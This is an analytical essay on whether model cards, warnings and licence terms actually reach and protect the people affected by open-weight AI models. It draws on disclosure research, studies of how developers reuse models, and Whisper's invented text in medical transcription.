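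Whether this works depends on how many buyers are careful and how much good terms cost. Let *p* be the product's price, *c* the cost of supplying it with bad terms, and *d* the extra cost of good terms. Suppose a share *r* of buyers reads the terms and refuses to buy if they are bad, while everyone else buys regardless. For each potential buyer, the seller earns *p* − *c* − *d* with good terms and (1 − *r*)(*p* − *c*) with bad ones. Good terms are more profitable when:

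r > d / (p − c)

If a program sells for $50 and costs $10 to supply, and good terms would cost another $4 per buyer, the seller has reason to offer them only if at least 10 percent of buyers are careful enough to refuse bad terms. If only 0.2 percent are, the seller will add only protections that cost less than 8 cents per buyer.

Schwartz and Wilde gave an example in which about a third of buyers had to be informed. Bakos and colleagues made their own rough estimate using one valuable term, a year of maintenance and support, whose price averaged 26 percent of the product's. They calculated that a seller would do better to lose every informed buyer than to include the term, and that this would probably remain true with at least ten times as many informed buyers. Marotta-Wurgler's second finding damages the argument even more, because if readers buy the product whatever the terms, no number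 of them will discipline the seller.

This does not prove that sellers offer bad terms. Bakos and colleagues point out that a company may behave well to protect its reputation, and one journalist who reads a document can inform thousands of people who never read it.

In some ways, the argument is more likely to hold for AI models. Amazon publishes the same weights for everyone, so if it corrects the confusion over units to keep one careful customer, later downloaders get the correction too. A large customer, such as a cloud company, that brings in a tenth of a model's revenue also has as much influence as a tenth of the buyers in the formula.

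But a releaser that gives its model away loses no revenue directly when a careful developer rejects it, and a volunteer who releases a model may not know it was rejected. Amazon can also give its largest customers private help or better contract terms, which would satisfy them without protecting anyone else.

More basically, the argument works only if the careful readers want the same things as the people they are supposed to protect. In the software studies, readers and non-readers would both use the program, but in the Ergo example, the software company reads the card and the patient receives the dose. The company will insist on a safer model if it expects to pay for accidents or lose hospitals' business, but perhaps not if a cheaper or more capable model brings in more money. The RISE Act would weaken its reason to insist, because the company, like Amazon, could claim immunity.

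### When people know the risk and misjudge it

A reader can also understand a disclosure and respond to it badly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins. They assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon students to be advisers or estimators. The advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators saw the advice, looked at the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value.

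Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Half of the experiment's conflict conditions kept this secret, and in the other half a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Cain, whose doctoral dissertation describes the experiment in detail, gives these averages:

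| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Difference from the true average of $18.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | −$1.68 |
| Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | +$2.00 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | +$6.00 |

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosure tripled the advisers' exaggeration. Advisers may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect called moral licensing. The estimators needed to discount the advice by another $4 to be as well off as before, and they generally discounted it too little.

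People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is unreliable. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up, others that it came from a person trying to push their answer down, and others that it was random. A final group got a vague warning that the source might have wanted to influence them. The suggested answers strongly affected the students' own, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

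A warning about the direction of the bias did no better than boilerplate, which suggests that making warnings specific may not solve the problem. But the students could only adjust a number in their heads. A software company that learns how Ergo fails can run its own tests or add a separate check on doses, so it does not have to rely on intuition.

Other researchers have confirmed only parts of the original result. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought they should put clients first and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. When Sah repeated a later experiment by Cain and colleagues, in which advisers recommended prices for houses, disclosure again made the advice more biased but had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice.

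Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the more encouraging experiments. They argue that many of these make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, an adviser may be sincere and still biased, which is harder to detect. This objection also applies to model cards, because an engineer who believes in a product may describe its test results too favourably without meaning to deceive.

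Disclosing a conflict of interest can even increase the pressure to follow advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people sometimes trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more obliged to comply, because refusing would frustrate the adviser's known interests. For example, a patient whose surgeon mentions being paid for each operation may worry that asking for a second opinion will sound like an accusation.

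Carnegie Mellon University reported a study in which experienced reviewers for a medical journal gave papers much the same ratings whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest, although most of the reviewers strongly believed they could correct for the bias. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment in which researchers mailed patients information about their doctors' ties to industry. The patients learned the facts, but the researchers cautioned against relying on disclosure to make patients account for bias in their decisions.

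These studies apply only indirectly, because they concern an adviser's motives, while a model card mainly describes a product's dangers. Their most relevant finding may be moral licensing. Immunity would already give Amazon a financial reason to publish a flaw without fixing it. If its engineers also felt that an honest warning had fulfilled their duty to patients, they might push less hard for a fix.

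### Shorter and clearer notices

When people don't read a disclosure, the usual remedy is to simplify it. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for privacy notices, along with warning boxes that highlight what readers would least expect. None of these informed people better or prevented unwise behaviour, according to the conclusion quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016).

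Ben-Shahar had already written a book against disclosure, so readers might have distrusted the result. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* recounts that the authors anticipated this and circulated a draft of the paper to colleagues before collecting the data. That made it harder to change the research question after seeing the results.

Presentation may still matter in some cases, despite the result of their experiment. The Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier research in which better presentation improved people's understanding of contract terms. In a 2013 experiment described by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, nearly 80 percent of people who got only a link to a privacy policy agreed without opening it, while people who saw the 451-word policy directly on the screen spent close to a minute looking at it. Most adults would need longer than that to read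 every word.

People who understand a notice may still not act on it. Simplifying a notice also removes information, and a developer may need the detail that makes a model card hard to read. If Amazon cut "in 35 of 38 cases the order used the abbreviation 'mcg'" to save space, more people might finish the card, but the software company would lose a detail that could help it prevent the error.

### Warnings on everything

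California's Proposition 65 is the best-known example of too many warnings. Approved by voters in 1986, it requires businesses to warn people before knowingly exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list has grown to roughly 900 chemicals. A business may omit the warning if the exposure is low enough, but must prove this in court if sued. Private citizens can sue over missing warnings and keep a quarter of the penalties, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

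A business faces much less risk from warning people unnecessarily than from failing to warn them. It can print a cheap sign instead of paying a laboratory to measure the exposure, so Californians see the warnings in car parks, hotels and furniture shops. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, a chemical that forms during roasting. The state exempted coffee the following year because it concluded that drinking coffee posed no significant cancer risk.

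A warning that appears on both coffee and paint stripper does not help a shopper tell which is riskier. These cases show why businesses warn too much, but not how much less attention shoppers give warnings as a result. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe the same "crying wolf" problem with prescription drugs, where long lists of side effects compete with advice on taking the medicine correctly.

Proposition 65 has also made some products safer without shoppers having to read a warning. In 2012 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers change the caramel colouring in their drinks after California listed a chemical in it. The companies denied that the colouring was dangerous but wanted to avoid putting a cancer warning on every can.

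Disclosure-for-immunity laws would create less of this pressure, because a warning on a model card would embarrass the developer but also help it obtain immunity. A drinks company gains only legal compliance from a Proposition 65 warning.

### Disclosures that changed behaviour

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in a 2003 study that diners began to favour cleaner restaurants and that inspection scores rose. They also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accepted the grades as an example of simple information that works.

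Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness figures in 2019 with more data. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades appeared, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

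Their criticism removes the best evidence that the grades made people healthier, but it does not directly challenge the finding that diners responded to the grades. Inspection scores may have risen because restaurants became cleaner, or because inspectors hesitated to give an 89 when one more point would earn an A. A disclosure can therefore change what people choose and how a company scores without reducing the harm it was meant to reduce.

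Nutrition labels have a similarly mixed record. After they became compulsory in the United States, sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell. Makers of low-fat dressings had already advertised their low fat content, so the new labels mainly exposed the products whose makers had not disclosed theirs. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that tastes were changing at the same time, and that people who cut down on one fatty food often ate more of another.

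Some disclosure laws have influenced those who must disclose more than those who read the disclosures. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research on laws that make drug companies reveal their payments to doctors. Prescriptions for several kinds of drugs fell in Massachusetts after it introduced such a law. The federal law barely changed the average payment, but companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Another study found that public disclosure reduced payments to doctors who had accepted less than $100 but increased them for those who had accepted more.

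Hospital report cards, which publish measures such as death rates, had a worse side effect, because hospitals and surgeons can improve these figures by avoiding the sickest patients as well as by treating patients better. A study by the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that report cards made providers more reluctant to treat severely ill patients and led to higher costs and worse results overall. Another researcher found that nursing home staff shifted effort from unreported aspects of care to those in the ratings.

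Even when mandated disclosure changes people's decisions, the effect may not last. Some states required doctors to give breast cancer patients information about their surgical options. The use of breast-conserving surgery rose by 6 to 13 percent, but the increase disappeared within three to twelve months.

### What made the difference

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued in their 2007 book, *Full Disclosure*, that disclosure works when the information fits into people's existing routines. Someone looking for dinner already walks up to the restaurant door, so a hygiene grade in the window takes no extra effort to find. The owner already watches how many customers come in and will notice if they leave after seeing a C. Disclosure succeeds when it changes readers' choices and those choices change what the discloser does.

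This explains much of the evidence, but not all of it:

| Disclosure | Do people see it while choosing? | Can they compare options easily? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grade | Yes, at the door | Yes, by letter | Diners' choices and inspection scores, but not clearly illness |
| Nutrition label | Yes, on the package | Yes, by standard figures | Some purchases, but overall diets much less |
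| Interest rate on a loan | Yes, before signing | In principle, but many misunderstand the rate | Awareness, with little sign of better terms |
| Hospital report card | Rarely | Only with effort | Which patients hospitals accepted |
| Software licence | Only if they click | No | Almost nothing |

American lenders have to state the annual percentage rate, a single figure that Congress designed for comparing loans, and borrowers have a strong financial reason to care about it. Yet Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that most consumers misunderstood how the rate applied and overestimated their finance charges by a factor of two. A simple figure is useful only if people know what it measures. Letter grades are easier to understand because most people already believe that an A is better than a C.

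The reader also needs an acceptable alternative. A diner who sees a poor grade can walk to the next restaurant, but a patient in an ambulance cannot compare hospitals. Readers of a software licence could choose another program, but they would have to read a second licence to know whether it was better. The diner also has the best reason to take the grade seriously, being the one who might get ill.

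Cosmetic changes to a disclosure are harder to make when an outsider produces the information. The county's inspectors chose the restaurant's grade and where the owner had to display it. An owner who wanted a better grade had to persuade an inspector, usually by cleaning the kitchen. A company that writes its own document can often improve it with better wording. Outside measurement does not prevent all manipulation, as the hospital report cards showed.

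The RISE Act and SB 3444 rely mainly on the developer's own documents, and neither requires a notice when someone chooses a model.

A legislator could instead try a score similar to a restaurant grade. An independent laboratory might give every popular model the same 2,000 medication orders, and Hugging Face could display each model's error rate beside the download button. A software company would see the figure while choosing a model and could compare it with the others. But Ergo can perform thousands of tasks, and its score on prescriptions would not measure how well it handles questions about balconies or chemistry. Releasers might train their models to pass that test, much as hospitals improved their figures by turning away difficult patients. Fine-tuning could also make the score wrong for the version the hospital buys, and the patient would never see the score.

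## Whether developers read model documents and pass warnings on

Studies of consumers may be a poor guide to model cards, whose main readers are developers. Chae and colleagues accept that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people, but argue that model cards are less likely to fail because their readers are "more sophisticated and technically capable". Developers consult model documents and complain about incomplete ones. There is much less evidence that warnings change their decisions, and developers usually drop even the short notices that licences require them to pass on.

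### What a capable reader adds

Chae and colleagues give no evidence for their argument and list experiments on developers' behaviour as future work. The argument is still plausible, because a software company may build a product on one model for a year, so an hour spent reading the model card is a small part of the work, whereas a shopper meets new terms on every website. The company's engineers can also repeat the tests reported in the card.

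Many people who download open-weight models are not experts. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 developers who use Hugging Face models in their software. Of these, 41.1 percent had one to three years of experience and only 7.4 percent had eight or more.

Technical knowledge can mislead a reader. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes a participant who thought a mention of bias referred to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. Participants also found it confusing to combine information from the original model's card and the fine-tuned version's card. Anyone checking an agent built on a fine-tuned Ergo would have to do the same.

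### How developers choose a model

Early research suggested that developers relied heavily on popularity and their own tests. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 developers who used Hugging Face. The developers typically decided whether to reuse a model, picked a few candidates, fine-tuned and compared them, and then deployed the best one. Almost all treated popularity as a useful sign of quality. Ten complained of missing details and nine said models performed differently than their publishers claimed, but only three raised security or privacy risks.

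By 2026 developers reported giving documentation more weight. When Ajibode and colleagues asked them to rate ten kinds of information, 37.5 percent called documentation critical, second only to the model's size at 40.3 percent. Only 13.9 percent said the same of download figures and 8.3 percent of likes. This is the best support for Chae and colleagues' argument. But only about 5 percent of invited developers took part, and those who care about documentation may have been more likely to respond. Popularity may also influence developers more than they realise. Hugging Face ranks models by a trending score, as Laufer and colleagues explain, and the ranking affects which model cards developers see.

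Documentation was a single item in the survey, so a developer who called it critical may have been thinking of the installation instructions. Developers' answers about the risks of reusing models are better evidence of what they look for. When asked for their top three risks, 42.1 percent chose performance that falls short of the claims and 31.6 percent chose poor documentation, compared with 20 percent for hidden bias and 18.9 percent for security flaws. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of how people perceive language models on Hugging Face, lists licensing, output quality, memory and deployment among its main topics, but not safety.

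Developers are therefore likely to notice some warnings more than others. Confusing micrograms with milligrams endangers the patient, but it also makes the software company's agent fail, so the engineers have a business reason to take the warning seriously. They have much less reason to care whether a criminal could use Ergo to make a weapon, because that would not affect their product.

When documents are incomplete, developers search GitHub and research papers, run small tests or choose another model. Testing can reveal errors that nobody disclosed, but it works better when developers know from the model card where to look. If Ergo fails in 38 of 2,000 orders, a test of 50 similar orders has about a 62 percent chance of revealing the error. If the engineers happened to write "micrograms" in full in every test order, the chance would be much lower, because 35 of the 38 errors involved the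 abbreviation "mcg".

Ajibode and colleagues also asked 50 people who publish models why their documents have gaps. Nearly two thirds said time pressure always or often prevented complete documentation, while about 13 percent blamed competitive concerns. Immunity would not give a volunteer more time, though it might persuade a company to pay for better documents. The survey did not offer fear of lawsuits as an answer. About 18 percent said the closest option, uncertainty about what was safe or appropriate to disclose, was always or often a problem.

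The survey also found that publishers and users expect to find information in different places. For example, 65 percent of publishers put test results in the README file, whereas users most often looked for them in the model card. Hugging Face displays the README file as the model card, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes, so this gap may be smaller than it appears.

### What happened when researchers added model cards

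*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43 percent had a model card, and these models received 90.5 percent of all downloads. Publishers may be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular, so these figures don't show that the cards attracted users.

To test the effect directly, a member of Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that it left alone. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the comparison models. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29 percent, with a 95 percent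 confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 percent, while the comparison models showed no significant change.

The experiment is weak evidence that model cards attract downloads, because the larger batch showed no benefit. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but they uploaded the two batches a week apart in November 2022, so the holiday fell within three weeks after each upload.

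Download counts provide no evidence that warnings change decisions. They do not show whether anyone read about the model's limitations, avoided an unsuitable use or added a safety check. A good warning might even reduce downloads, because a company that needed correct doses would choose another model. A more useful experiment would show some developers "38 errors in 2,000 orders" and others "may make mistakes in medical settings", then count how many in each group added a check on doses.

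If model cards do attract downloads, releasers have a reason to write them even without an offer of immunity. That reason applies mostly to the parts that make a model appealing or easy to use. Of the 32,111 cards Liang and colleagues examined, 74.3 percent had a section on training and only 17.4 percent had one on limitations.

### What survives copying and adaptation

The warning about micrograms may have to be passed on several times before it reaches the hospital. A stranger might compress Ergo to run on cheaper chips and repost it. Another developer might fine-tune that copy or merge its weights with another model's. The software company might then build its agent on the result.

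A model's card is a text file stored with the weights, so anyone who copies the model can easily keep the card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports that cards for adapted models often extend the original card, though some do not clearly name the original model. But Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models' cards are only about half as long as those of the original models, which suggests that much of the original text is lost.

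Merging causes a further problem, because the new model has two parents and a warning about either may no longer be true of it. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 36 percent of publishers and 24.2 percent of users said that overlapping adaptations made a model's history hard to trace. Only 31.4 percent of users had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. If the software company had started from an adaptation of an adaptation of Ergo, it might never have looked at Amazon's card.

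Licences are easier to trace through these steps than warnings, because they have standard names and wording that software can search for. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 adapted models with their parent models and found that the licence had changed in 15 percent of cases.

Many more licence terms disappear when a developer puts a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of popular models with those of 136,375 software projects that used them. Some licences written for AI models forbid harmful uses and require the next developer to repeat the restrictions. Only 0.4 percent of projects using such models kept a licence of that type. Across all types of licence, 35.5 percent of links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424) conflicted with the model's terms.

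The share that broke the law may be much lower. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a European Union compatibility table, which ignores restrictions specific to AI, only 3.2 percent of the links conflicted. They also counted any project whose code loaded a model, but such a project may fetch the weights from Hugging Face without redistributing them, in which case its developer might not have to repeat the licence. Even so, someone who read only the project's licence would not learn about the restrictions, and a warning could be lost in the same way.

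The same research group later studied a simpler duty. People who redistribute work under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, must keep the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 percent of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Even among applications that used models with both the text and the notice, only 5.75 percent kept the notice. Most of these developers knew how to document software, since 74.2 percent of the applications had complete licence documents of their own.

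| What the next developer should have kept | Step | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| The same licence label | Model to adapted model | 85% |
| A dataset's copyright notice | Dataset to model | 28% |
| A model's copyright notice | Model to application | 6% |
| A licence with AI-specific restrictions | Model to application | 0.4% |

These results count against the sophisticated-reader argument, because capable developers failed at the simple task of copying a copyright notice. Developers might be more likely to pass on a warning about wrong doses, since it helps their own customers and a copyright notice does not. But the software company might lose a sale by giving the hospital that warning, a risk it would not run by passing on a copyright notice.

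Under SB 3444, and possibly under the RISE Act, Amazon could keep its immunity even if its warning got lost on the way.

### Why a use policy may not bind the next user

A releaser can require people to pass on its terms, but they may ignore the requirement. Google's licence for its Gemma models required anyone who distributed an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when developers changed that licence, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that don't contain Google's restrictions.

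Google might have had trouble enforcing its terms in court. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably does not cover model weights, which courts could regard as purely functional, though courts have not settled the question. If Amazon has no copyright in Ergo, people may not need its permission to copy the weights, and the conditions attached to that permission would be much harder to enforce.

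Amazon could rely on contract law instead, but only against people who agreed to its terms. Hosted AI services typically make users accept the terms before they can start, although very few users read them, as Newman and Sawicki (2026) note in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. Open-weight releasers sometimes just link to a policy. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are generally sceptical of linked terms unless the user knew about them or had clear notice. Ergo's licence includes its acceptable use policy, so a company that downloaded the model from Amazon's page would find it hard to deny that it had notice. Someone who downloaded a reposted copy without the licence might never have agreed to any terms.

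A separate policy is even weaker when the model also has a standard open-source licence, as most Qwen models do. Apache 2.0 does not require people who redistribute a model to obey a separate list of forbidden uses, and Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence does not allow for one.

Developers have also shown little interest in going to court to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024 that no developer had sought damages or a court order, although some had suspended users' accounts. Licences for image models forbade making intimate pictures of people without their consent, but many users made them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used open models to make such pictures, but the models' developers did not sue.

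An unenforceable policy can still influence people who have something to lose. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) predicts that private companies will comply because breaking the terms carries legal risk. That is a reasonable expectation for a medical software firm with lawyers and insurance, but there is little reason to expect the same of an anonymous user who wants to commit a crime.

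A statute could require warnings about known failures to stay with a model, much as California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, protects the hidden markers that identify AI-generated content. Under the Act, a provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the system's ability to add the markers. If the provider learns that the company has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must stop using the system. But a releaser of open weights would rarely learn that somebody had deleted a warning, and revoking the licence would not delete the copy already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley prefer laws that directly forbid harmful uses, so that enforcement does not depend on a company's private terms.

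### Whether software could read and carry the warnings

A coding agent could read a model card and write tests for the dangers it describes, but it may overlook a warning if nobody tells it to look for one.

*Graph-of-Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model summarises other models' README files to help choose between them. The instructions call for details such as the model's subject area, the tasks it does well and its size, so a warning about micrograms has no obvious place in the summary. *SEMAG* (2026), which describes a system for writing code, includes instructions for an agent to find the three "best" language models for a task and give reasons. The instructions do not define "best" or mention known failures. A line about risks would be easy to add to either set of instructions, but neither example shows that agents already read model cards for safety.

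An agent also can't read a warning that an earlier developer deleted. Chae and colleagues suggest future work could make model cards machine-readable, sign them cryptographically and have sites such as Hugging Face automatically copy information to adapted models. Amazon's warning could become a record of the type of error, the abbreviation that triggers it, the error rate, the exact version of Ergo and a link to the 2,000 test orders. A digital signature would prove that Amazon wrote the record and that nobody had altered it.

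The high survival rate of licence labels gives some reason for optimism, because a label is a single field that people and software can easily copy. Jewitt and colleagues have built a prototype that compares licences automatically. It could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications, although developers would still have to adopt the suggestion.

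Warnings are harder to automate than licences because somebody first has to record them in a standard form. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 26,192 models in one group had their performance recorded in a form that software could read. Developers are also wary of the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components and origins. None of the publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey chose tools for generating such lists as a potential improvement, and 32 percent expected people to resist them. One user complained that most tools produce "hallucinated or incomplete data".

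Even a record copied without errors can become false once someone fine-tunes the model, and Amazon's signature would not show whether the warning still held. Hugging Face could mark the copied warning "not retested" until someone ran the 2,000 orders on the new version. If few developers did so, adapted models would end up with long lists of old warnings, and readers might learn to ignore them, as Californians may ignore Proposition 65 signs.

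Hugging Face could copy the record only to models on its own site. The hospital buys its agent from the software company and may never visit Hugging Face, so the company would still have to decide whether to pass on the warning.

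## What each affected party can do with a warning

Even if a warning stays with every copy of a model and someone reads it, it helps only as far as that reader can act on it. An engineer may be able to repair the model, while a doctor can only check what it writes. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image received no warning, so she could do nothing beforehand.

### A disclosed flaw in medical software

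Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight model for turning speech into text, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. OpenAI's model card for *whisper-large-v3*, a widely used version, lists this flaw and recommends against using the model in high-risk domains. OpenAI also urges developers to test Whisper in their own setting and concedes that nobody can restrict a released model to its intended uses. But the card does not report how often Whisper invents text or mention that long pauses make this more likely.

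Koenecke, Choi and colleagues supplied those details in *Careless Whisper*. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper and found invented text in 1.4 percent of the transcriptions. Of those transcriptions with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition. Invented text appeared in 1.7 percent of transcriptions for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2 percent for everyone else. People with aphasia pause for longer, and Whisper tends to fill pauses with words.

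The 1.4 percent rate is for recordings that averaged only ten seconds. If each ten-second stretch of a 15-minute medical visit carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72 percent. Real visits would differ, since some have few pauses. But a doctor who had read only that Whisper "may" add text could easily greatly underestimate the risk. OpenAI's hosted version later improved, and by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 faulty recordings still produced inventions. Anyone running a downloaded copy would have had to install an improvement themselves.

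Hospitals adopted Whisper despite the warning. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was addressing the problem. It had fine-tuned the model on medical language and required clinicians to approve each note. But it also erased the original recordings, for what it called data safety reasons, so nobody could check a doubtful sentence against what the patient had said.

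### What a downstream developer can repair

A company like Nabla has the most options because it holds the weights. It could choose another model. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed through five competitors' services and found no comparable invented text, although choosing recordings on that basis favoured the competitors.

The company could also keep Whisper and add protection around it. A voice activity detector can stop silent audio from reaching the model, and a filter can delete phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". Whisper's own software has settings that help, including a threshold for deciding that nobody is speaking. But vLLM, a program that companies use to run models efficiently, does not offer that threshold (Zolkepli, 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*). A developer could read the advice to use it,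 then switch to vLLM for speed and lose the protection without noticing.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Zolkepli trained Whisper on silence, music and noise paired with empty transcripts, so that it learned to write nothing for such clips. He also included synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that it would still transcribe them when somebody said them. Each training run needed one graphics chip and 16,000 short clips. In a small test of 42 silent clips, the best version wrote words on 1 clip (2.4 percent), down from 26 (61.9 percent).

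The repair raised the English word error rate from 3.5 to 4.1 percent and the average character error rate across 58 languages from 30.5 to 39.8 percent. A company with only English-speaking patients might accept these increases, but a hospital in Malaysia might not. An earlier fine-tuned version from the Malaysian company Mesolitica wrote words on only 16.7 percent of the silent clips, but it also missed more real speech, which in a clinic could include the mention of an allergy. It recovered just 41.1 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 68 percent for the model it came from.

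Developers can also adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the rate of invented text on audio without speech from 86.88 to 27.33 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. People outside OpenAI can make such repairs because the weights are open, which is an advantage over a closed model with the same flaw.

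Even a perfect warning would leave a developer with some of the problem. Zolkepli's best version still wrote words 47.8 percent of the time on real recordings without a voice, which are harder than plain silence. These tests do not measure how many medical notes would be wrong, because a consultation is mostly speech.

### What a clinic and its doctors can check

A hospital considering a finished scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, usually can't retrain the model. It can test the product on its own patients, require the seller to keep recordings until a doctor has approved the note, or refuse to buy it.

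Testing need not take much time. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that filling in the assessment form took a median of 38 seconds. Of the assessed notes, 18 percent omitted information and 11.5 percent included invented information. Nineteen notes, or 5.3 percent, had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes would have had such an error. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers who chose when to do the assessments, but it is more useful to the hospital than a general statement that AI makes mistakes.

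The hospital then depends on its doctors to catch the errors. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians made no changes to 14.9 percent of the notes that had editing data. Some of those notes were probably fine, since two thirds of the assessed notes had no problems. A simulation with planted errors gives better evidence. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

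Warning doctors that an AI scribe makes mistakes does not give them more time to check its notes. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes staff responsible for checking every note before it enters the record. Corrections also take up some of the time the software is supposed to save, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes in connection with a study of 146,000 patient conversations. A hospital could make checking faster by having the scribe highlight doses and diagnoses and play back the relevant few seconds of audio, but playback isn't possible if the product deletes the recording.

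Buyers may also struggle to learn what they are buying. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a study of AI scribes on the British market, found that 51 products, or 42 percent, required a doctor to contact the seller or book a demonstration. It concludes that clinicians may be unable to verify whether a product meets the health service's safety standards. Clinicians are even less likely to see a warning on the underlying model's card.

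### What patients and ordinary users can catch

Patients sometimes notice errors that doctors miss. An English patient received a letter with a diagnosis of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, when the test result had been "null demyelination". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) also describes a scribe that replaced one drug with a similarly named one, and another that recorded advice to keep taking Prozac when the doctor had never mentioned the drug. These scribes may not use Whisper, but such errors would be equally hard to spot in a fluent note from any model.

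A patient needs to know that an AI scribe wrote the note and that the drug names are worth checking, and a short notice could explain both. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) recommends telling patients about scribes when they book. In its survey, nearly 90 percent of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were unaware of a scribe being used, though many of their appointments may not have involved one.

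Such a notice costs almost nothing, but it helps mainly people who can judge the record. One patient who caught a false diagnosis was a healthcare professional. A patient unfamiliar with demyelination might reasonably have trusted the letter. Healthwatch England cautions that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than doctors writing their own notes, so a patient who refuses the scribe may not get a more accurate record.

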